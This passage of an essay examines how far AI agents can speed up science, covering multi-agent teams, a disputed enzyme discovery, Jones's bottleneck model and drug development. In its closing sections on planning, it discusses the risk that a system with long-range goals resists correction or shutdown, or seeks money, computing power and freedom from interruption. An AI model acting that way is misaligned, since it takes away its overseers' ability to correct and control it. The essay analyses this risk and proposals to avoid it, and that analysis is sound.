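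### Whether role labels add knowledge

Two copies of a model have the same weights, so calling one a chemist and the other a statistician gives neither any new knowledge. The labels might still help, because models can fail to connect two stored facts when nothing prompts them to recall both. An instruction to look for statistical mistakes may lead a copy to use knowledge it otherwise wouldn't.

In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2024), Zheng, Pei and colleagues asked models from four families 2,410 factual questions and tried 162 roles as labels. On average, the answers were no more accurate with a role label than without one. Those models are now old, and factual questions leave little room for a role to change how a model approaches a problem, though a label can't give a newer model a fact it lacks either.

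Agents can still come to know different things through what they read. If ten agents each fill a context window of 1 million tokens with different articles, they hold about 940 articles between them, and each is temporarily a specialist in its own set. They divide the reading for much the same reason that people specialize, which is that none of them can hold all of it. A large enough context window that the model could use reliably would make this division of labour unnecessary.

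The context window becomes a limit again when a coordinator has to combine what the agents have read. If 950 agents each sent the coordinator a 2,000-token report, the reports would total 1.9 million tokens, nearly twice what the window holds. The coordinator would have to work from shorter summaries or add a layer of managers, and either could lose details, a problem that large human teams also have.

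### When several agents do better than one

A team of agents beats a single agent mainly on tasks that split into independent parts. Anthropic's engineering article *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that a lead agent with several helpers scored 90.2% higher than a single agent on the company's own research test. The team did especially well when the helpers could search for many things at once, such as the board members of a long list of companies.

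Some of that gain probably came from reading more. Anthropic's teams of agents used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and single agents used about four times as many. In a separate test of finding information on the web, token use accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. A single agent with the same token budget might have closed much of the gap, but it would have taken longer and might have run out of context.

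Kim, Gu and colleagues made a fairer comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) by giving single agents and teams the same tools and similar token budgets. They tested 180 combinations of model, task and team structure. On financial analysis, where agents could study different parts of a company separately, teams with a coordinator scored 81% higher than a single agent. On a planning task based on the game Minecraft, every type of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. Each step in that task uses materials left over from the step before, so an agent that starts with an incomplete account of the earlier steps is likely to make mistakes.

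A calculation shows how handovers could cause losses of this size. Suppose a task has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 98% of the time. Working alone, it completes the task 67% of the time. Now suppose a team hands the work over ten times and loses an essential detail in 5% of handovers. Its success rate falls to 40%, even though each agent still gets 98% of steps right.

Teams helped less on tasks that a single agent could already do fairly well. In these tests, the advantage tended to disappear once a single agent's success rate passed about 45%. Models have improved a lot since 2025, so a single agent may now be enough for many tasks where teams used to do better. But stronger models also make larger tasks possible, and some of those will be easy to split among agents.

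### Searching for enzymes with 950 agents

Searching DNA suits a large group of agents because each can examine its own part of the data without waiting for the others. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system this way. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that about 950 agents worked for 21 hours. That is at most about 20,000 hours of work, or about ten years for one person working full time.

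The agents were looking for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA and that biologists use in genetic engineering. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that ordinary search programs sort sequences by features people choose in advance, so they miss oddities nobody thought to look for. A human expert can notice such oddities, but the databases hold billions of protein sequences and double in size every four years.

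The agents surveyed 1.9 billion protein clusters. They found 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20 for further study, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026). One of the best candidates came from jumbo phages, unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. In these viruses, the enzyme comes with a partner gene and a row of repeated units, each about 200 DNA letters long. CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, also has a row of repeats.

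Records of the agents' work show that Claude found the repeats by reading the DNA, not by running a program to detect them. Yoon and colleagues also found signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. They report that the repeats are highly active when one such virus infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria. But Hunt reports that in early October nobody knew what the system does.

This search depended more on the number of agents than on broad recall. An expert shown the right stretch of DNA might have noticed the repeats too, but no expert could have looked at so many stretches. All 950 agents were good at noticing repeats, but because they were copies of one model, they would also all tend to miss any kind of oddity that Claude is bad at noticing.

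### The dispute with Copenhagen

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who worked at the University of Copenhagen, says that his team had already found the system. He had studied it for four years and his team often used Claude, according to *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog, yapay zekayı eğittiğinden* (2026), a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı. He suspected that Anthropic's discovery had drawn on his work. *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Irish Times, reports that the team had shared its research with Claude. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not see them.

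Hunt reports that by October, Mestre was calling Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding" as his team's unpublished work. He did not accuse the company of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic had suggested.

According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Claude needed "only high-level direction from our scientists". Even high-level direction can matter a great deal. Yoon and colleagues write that they chose reverse transcriptases as the test case, so people picked the enzyme family before the agents began. The records can show how an agent noticed the repeats, but not how much the scientists already knew about where a search was likely to succeed.

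Two groups could also have found the same system independently, since anyone looking for odd reverse transcriptases in the same databases might find it. If so, the Copenhagen team deserves credit for finding it first, and the agents still did useful work. But comparing 21 hours with four years would be misleading, because studying a system takes much longer than spotting it. Anthropic's figure also leaves out the time its staff spent preparing the search and running experiments.

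### What copies can and can't replace

Of the things a team provides, working hours are the easiest for AI agents to replace. A laboratory that needs more analysis done can run more copies of an agent, as long as the work divides well and the laboratory can pay for the computing. Pooling expertise, the function at the centre of Jones's theory, matters much less among copies, because each one has the same stored knowledge. Adding copies doesn't improve access to equipment, such as a microscope they have to share.

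Even copies of the same AI can usefully check each other's work. A reviewer agent that starts with an empty context hasn't followed the reasoning that led to a mistake, so it may notice a wrong number or a citation that doesn't support a claim. In tests by Kim, Gu and colleagues, errors grew to about 17 times the single-agent level when agents worked separately and nobody checked their results, but to only about four times the single-agent level when there was a coordinator.

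But copies of a model also share blind spots. Suppose they all overlook the same 40% of errors, and each copy has a 50% chance of catching any other error. One copy then catches 30% of all errors. Four copies catch 56%, compared with 76% for four independent readers who each catch 30%. No number of copies could catch more than 60%.

Discussion between copies of a model doesn't necessarily improve their answers. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate school mathematics problems, giving nine answers per problem in total. The debates reached 83% accuracy, while taking the most common of nine separate answers reached 88%. Copies that read each other's answers can adopt each other's mistakes, whereas separate attempts at least vary by chance.

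Using models from different companies should bring more independence, but perhaps not much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong in one set of multiple-choice tests, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance among three wrong options. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them, perhaps because they were trained on much of the same text. An independent view may therefore have to come from a person, or from a test that doesn't depend on any model's judgment, such as running the code or repeating the experiment.

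## What still limits research when memory does not

Repeating an experiment takes as long for a researcher who remembers the whole literature as for anyone else. Even if AI lifted the burden of knowledge, other steps could still slow research. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) built a model to estimate how much those steps matter. He treats research as a set of tasks, such as choosing a question, collecting data and writing up results. He assumes that people can do all of these tasks and machines can do some. In the model, the effect of AI depends on the share of tasks it does, how well it does them, and how strongly the tasks depend on one another.

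A rocket with a thousand perfect parts and no engine doesn't fly, so averaging the quality of its parts in the ordinary way gives the wrong answer. The missing engine is a bottleneck, something that limits the whole result however good the rest is. Jones represents bottlenecks in research with a generalized mean:

A = (Σ wᵢrᵢ^θ)^(1/θ).

Here rᵢ is the output of task i, wᵢ is that task's share of the project, and θ sets how far strong tasks can make up for weak ones. A lower θ makes weak tasks count more. In the table, every task starts at 1, and then half of them improve.

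| Kind of average | θ | Result if half the tasks rise to 100 | Result if half rise without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1 | 50.5 | No limit |
| Geometric | 0 | 10 | No limit |
| Weaker bottlenecks | −0.5 | 3.3 | 4 |
| Harmonic | −1 | 1.98 | 2 |
| Minimum | −∞ | 1 | 1 |

Jones thinks that research is often close to the harmonic case, in which the formula becomes

A = 1 / Σ(wᵢ/rᵢ).

Jones said in his 2026 talk that "bottlenecks kill infinities". If half the tasks become infinitely productive and the rest stay at 1, the infinitely productive half adds nothing to the sum and the other half adds 0.5, so the average is 2. If 90% of the tasks become infinitely productive, the average is 10.

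### What the freed researchers do next

These averages assume that nobody puts more effort into the remaining tasks. In Jones's full model, a laboratory has a fixed budget and moves money and people to where they help most, which makes a large difference.

Suppose 100 researchers are spread evenly over ten tasks, with an output of 1 on each. If AI takes over five of the tasks and does them perfectly, all 100 researchers can work on the other five, which doubles the output on each to 2. The harmonic average across all ten tasks then rises to 4, compared with 2 if the researchers had not moved. If AI takes over nine tasks and all 100 researchers work on the last one, its output rises to 10 and the average to 100. In general, when AI does a fraction a of the tasks perfectly, the average is 1/(1 − a) if the researchers it replaces don't move to the remaining tasks and 1/(1 − a)² if they all do.

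Jones starts from a more realistic position, in which people account for about two-thirds of research spending, and machines, buildings and materials for the rest. With θ = −1, his formulas give these upper limits:

| What becomes infinitely productive | Most that progress can speed up |
|---|---|
| Half of the non-human inputs | 1.44 times |
| All of the non-human inputs | 2.25 times |
| All of those and a quarter of human tasks | 4 times |
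| All of those and 90% of human tasks | 225 times |

The last figure assumes that telescopes, centrifuges and laboratory buildings improve without limit along with AI. If half of the non-human spending goes to things that AI can't improve, the same formula gives a limit of about 18 instead of 225. Once people no longer do most of the work, instruments that hardly mattered before become the main constraint.

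In this model, the share of research tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. For progress to become ten times as fast, AI has to take over slightly more than half of what human researchers do now, however good it is at its tasks. If it takes over 60%, machines must also become roughly 100 times as productive as they are now. If it takes over 80%, they only need to become about ten times as productive. These figures assume that people do half of all research tasks at the start, a share Jones chose for illustration and did not measure.

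A much smaller acceleration would still matter. Productivity growth of 1.8% a year multiplies output by about 15 over 150 years, while growth of 2.6% multiplies it by nearly 50. Jones warns that long-run gains could be smaller than initial ones if idea depletion makes each further step harder.

Moving people to a task also helps only if more people can do it faster. The model assumes that doubling the number of researchers on any task doubles the output. That is reasonable for labelling images or interviewing patients, but ten biologists can't make a cell culture grow ten times as fast as one can. A single project whose last tenth is pure waiting can gain at most tenfold, not a hundredfold.

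### From team members to tasks

Most of these results depend on the value of θ, and Jones's main evidence for it comes from a study of teams. Ahmadpoor and Jones (2019), in *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention*, examined 24 million papers and 3.9 million US patents. They gave each person a score for citation impact and looked for the kind of average that best predicted citations to joint work. For two co-authors who score 1 and 4, the arithmetic mean (θ = 1) is 2.5 and the harmonic mean (θ = −1) is 1.6. They estimated θ separately in hundreds of fields and found that it was negative in all of them and about −1 in the median field, so a team's impact depended more on its less-cited members than on its more-cited ones.

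Jones acknowledges that this study compared people, not machines, but argues that the same principles apply. That is a large step, because co-authors don't correspond to tasks. Two statisticians on a paper may do the same job, and one biologist may do six different ones, so the study can't show what happens when a particular task improves. People also choose whom to share each project with. A famous professor might save her boldest ideas for famous colleagues and give a new student something safer. The student's low score would then predict fewer citations without causing them.

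The scores also cover only the range of human ability, while the model's most striking results concern machines far outside that range. In addition, researchers redesign their work when part of it becomes much easier. When the price of DNA sequencing fell sharply, biologists began to sequence whole populations and extinct species, which nobody would have planned at the old price. Estimates from existing papers by teams can't capture such adjustments, which would make bottlenecks weaker in the long run than they first appear.

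Jones has other reasons for expecting strong bottlenecks. Under Amdahl's law in computing, the speed of a program is the harmonic average of the speeds of its parts, weighted by the work in each. The same arithmetic holds exactly for any project whose steps must follow one another. He also points out that a computer can run in seconds a regression that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not obviously sped up to match. Over the last 50 years, the amount of computing a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 10¹⁷, while economy-wide productivity has roughly tripled.

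These comparisons make an arithmetic average very hard to believe. They are poor evidence that θ is exactly −1, since, as Jones concedes, nobody has a good measure of progress in economics. He proposes a better test, in which experimenters would vary how well individual tasks in a benchmark are done and measure the effect on the final result. The exact value matters because, if AI does half the tasks perfectly and nobody switches tasks, the limit is 2 at θ = −1 but 4 at θ = −0.5.

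### A proof and a drug

A proof that software can check is close to the best case for an AI researcher, because choosing a problem, looking for an argument, writing it up and checking it can all happen on a computer. Suppose a proof would take a mathematician 1,000 hours, including 50 to choose the problem and state it exactly. If AI did the other 950 hours' work almost instantly, the project would take about a twentieth of the time. OpenAI's 2026 results followed this pattern, because its model worked on problems that people had already posed.

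The remaining 50 hours are not trivial. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but someone has to check that the statement is the one mathematicians intended. People who want to use the ideas elsewhere must also read the proof, and they read no faster than before, so a large number of new correct proofs adds to their burden of knowledge.

A drug might take twelve years to develop: three to find a target and design a molecule, two to test it in cells and animals, six to test it in patients, and one for regulators to review the results. If AI did the first step instantly, the drug would still take nine years, only a quarter less. Jones sees AlphaFold similarly, as having solved one important task in drug design but left a long series of experiments to do.

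The industry's history supports him. Scannell and colleagues (2012), in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, found that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, after inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. Over the same period, the number of candidate molecules a chemist could make per year rose perhaps 800-fold, and sequencing became vastly faster. Regulation and competition from good older drugs also contributed to the decline, so the bottleneck doesn't account for all of it. But the decline shows that enormous gains in some research tasks can fail to produce more drugs.

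Cheaper and better drug design can increase the number of drugs that arrive each year without shortening the time each one takes to develop. If design used to take 40% of a company's budget and now costs nothing, the company can run two-thirds more trials for the same money. If better design also raises the success rate from one drug in ten to three in ten, the company gets five times as many successful drugs. Each drug still takes nine years, and the increase does not appear until the first of the new trials finish.

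A better drug can also make its own trial smaller. To compare two groups of patients by the usual statistical standards, researchers need about

n = 16(σ/δ)²

people in each group, where δ is the drug's average effect and σ is the spread of outcomes among patients. A drug with an effect of 0.2σ needs 400 patients per group, while one with twice the effect needs only 100. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs in them barely work. He predicts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10.

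Jones takes the idea of "marginal returns to intelligence" from Amodei's essay but reaches a more cautious answer. Much of their disagreement is about whether better ideas reduce the amount of testing a field needs. Jones's model fixes each task's share in advance, so it can't easily represent a drug so effective that it needs only a small trial. Amodei's argument is weaker for diseases that may have no highly effective drug, because better drug design shortens trials only if such a drug is possible.

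### Waiting, equipment, missing data and checks

Some limits would remain even for a researcher with perfect memory and excellent judgment. Suppose a chemist wants to find which of 1,024 narrow temperature bands contains the point at which a material breaks down, and each test takes a week. With one furnace, she can test the middle of the range, discard the half that the result rules out, and repeat, finishing in ten weeks. With 31 furnaces, she can divide the remaining range into 32 parts each week and finish in two weeks, and with 1,023 furnaces she can finish in one week.

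If old papers narrow the possibilities to 32 bands, a chemist who has read them needs only five weeks with a single furnace. Knowledge and equipment can both reduce the number of rounds, and each can partly replace the other. But each test takes a week, so neither can get the answer faster than that unless theory or earlier measurements already give it.

Some data don't exist yet, so no paper contains them. If a drug causes a dangerous reaction in one patient in 1,000, about 3,000 people must take it for a 95% chance of seeing the reaction at least once. Agrawal and colleagues expect the gains from AI to differ between data-rich biology and parts of physics where anomalies, observations that current theory can't explain, are scarce. Cosmologists still don't know what dark matter is, even with excellent telescopes. An AI model that remembered every paper on the subject would have only the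 same observations to work from, though it might notice something in them that people had missed.

Checking also takes time, and the amount depends on the field. Even if work is 98% correct, a single error in the rest can ruin a research project. If an AI model does ten hours' work in a moment and a person needs two hours to check it, that task can go at most five times as fast. Jones notes that an AI able to verify its own work reliably could take on a much larger share of research. Lean already makes this possible for formal proofs. Better software could do much of the checking in other fields, but a claim about a new material would still need another sample and another measurement.

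### Whether AI research has sped up

AI research is a good place to look for a large effect, because Jones expects AI to help most with jobs done entirely on a computer. The evidence from Google DeepMind is mixed. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company reported in October that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organizational investment.

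In an interview on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help scientists design, train and debug successor systems, a major factor in the company's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) also links this help to the company's faster launch schedule.

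The two statements can both be true. A company can release models more often without their capabilities growing faster. AI's help could also be a major reason progress has stayed on trend, if progress would otherwise have slowed as easier improvements ran out. And things may have changed between the period the October report covered and late November. But the October finding is better evidence for the period it covers, because Kavukcuoglu's remark came without a measurement and a technology company has commercial reasons to describe its progress this way.

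Jones's model can explain why research might not visibly speed up even if AI writes most of the code. If programming takes 30% of a research team's time and becomes instant, a project finishes at most 1.4 times as fast unless people can also speed up the rest. Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. AI's share of the work could still be large, since someone may spend five minutes directing a change that would once have taken a day, but people had to be available for most changes. Training runs, which are the experiments of AI research, also limit its speed because they take time and scarce chips, even though they happen on a computer.

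Judgment may be another constraint, as Chandra and colleagues suspect it is for agents in theoretical physics. Better recall won't help if a model stops at its first idea or can't tell which of its results matter. These weaknesses need not be permanent, because new models appear every few months and developers could train them to make several attempts and compare them. Better models would not, however, shorten a study that has to follow patients for five years.

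### Four kinds of planning

Scientists often pursue a goal for decades, for several reasons, some of which come from their own limits. Their example therefore doesn't show that an AI system would need long-range goals to do hard science. Such goals would be worrying, because a system that cares about distant outcomes may have reasons to resist people who want to correct it or switch it off.

People plan careers largely because training is slow. A student who spends six years learning immunology is betting that the field will still have good problems in 20 years. If she is wrong, she loses much of the benefit of her training and has to learn another field as a newcomer. An AI model can work on immunology in the morning and geology in the afternoon without committing to either. People also plan careers to secure a salary, a reputation and a permanent post, none of which a model needs to do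 research.

Research teams have to coordinate partly because training is slow. Specialists must agree on a plan early because none of them can do the others' work, and replacing one may take months. AI agents with the same stored knowledge can swap tasks more easily, but they still have to divide up the work, pass on results and share equipment such as telescopes, which can point in only one direction at a time.

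The problem being studied determines the order of a project's steps. Researchers studying how a diet affects ageing in mice must decide at the start which blood samples to take. If they realise after two years that they needed samples from young animals, they must start again with new mice. Perfect recall of earlier studies would help them anticipate the mistake, but they would still have to think two years ahead.

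The choice of experiments also comes from the problem. If four explanations are equally likely, an experiment that separates them into two pairs is usually better than one that tests a single explanation against the other three. Information theory expresses the advantage as

gain = H(T) − E[H(T | result)],

where H(T) is the uncertainty about which explanation is true, and the second term is the uncertainty that will remain, on average, after the result. The experiment that splits the explanations evenly gains 1 bit, and the other gains about 0.81. Any researcher, human or not, needs some way to make this choice.

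Choosing the best next experiment doesn't always require a long plan. The chemist with one furnace can test the middle of the remaining range every week. But sometimes the best next step yields no information. A biologist may have to spend a year breeding a strain of mice before any experiment is possible. A researcher who counted only the information from the next step would never breed them, so researchers have to compare sequences of steps.

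### Planning without goals of one's own

People disagree about whether such planning requires goals. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks the two are hard to separate. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (2023), he argues that long tasks contain unforeseen obstacles, and that a system that keeps getting around them to reach a particular outcome behaves as if it wants that outcome, whatever happens inside it. Research fits this description of long tasks well, because scientists can't list the obstacles before meeting them.

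Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that a system that chooses its own actions should learn faster than one that only answers questions, because it can decide which data to collect, which experiments to run and which lines of thought to pursue. He also argues that competition would favour such a system.

These arguments make a good case that strong researchers need to steer by outcomes while they work, but a weaker case that the steering must extend beyond the task. A chess program plans many moves ahead and gets around its opponent's defences, yet it does nothing to ensure there will be another game. Soares could reply that a chessboard is a closed world, while a research project gives a system reasons to secure money, computing power and freedom from interruption. Even a goal that ends with the project could provide those reasons if the project lasts for years.

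Other researchers have proposed systems that do science without goals of their own. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes research as a collection of services, each with a limited task, that people combine as needed. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world instead of acting in it. One part generates theories that could explain the data, and another answers questions by estimating probabilities that account for uncertainty about the theories. People could choose an experiment by asking what each theory predicts for each possible test, then picking the test expected to provide the most information.

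A question-answering system can still become part of an agent. If a program repeatedly queries the system for the action that would best achieve some result, carries out that action and reports back, the two together pursue the result even though the system itself has no goal. The proposal's safety therefore depends on who controls the questions and actions, as well as on how developers build the model. Bengio and colleagues also have to show that a system trained to explain data can match one that has practised research by trial and error.

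The burden of knowledge bears on only part of this dispute. Human scientists plan their careers over decades largely because people learn slowly and can't easily change fields, so the length of their ambitions is weak evidence about what an AI system would need. But the theory is about how much a researcher has to learn, so it can't settle whether a system that plans a two-year experiment must want anything beyond the result, or whether training on long projects would give it such wants.

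OpenAI's mathematical results are similarly limited evidence. They show that a system without anything like a career can solve hard problems that other people chose, typically in a few hours of computing, but it may still need to plan over outcomes during those hours.

Requiring people to approve every experiment slows research more when the experiments are short. A laboratory that runs 20 experiments in a row, each lasting three months, needs five years. If a person takes a full day to approve each one, that adds 20 days, or about 1%. An agent testing software might run 20,000 one-minute experiments in two weeks, and a day's delay before each would stretch the work to more than 50 years. People would have to approve such experiments in large batches or set limits in advance. Leaving every choice of experiment to people would therefore slow drug trials only slightly, but it would slow AI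 research a great deal.
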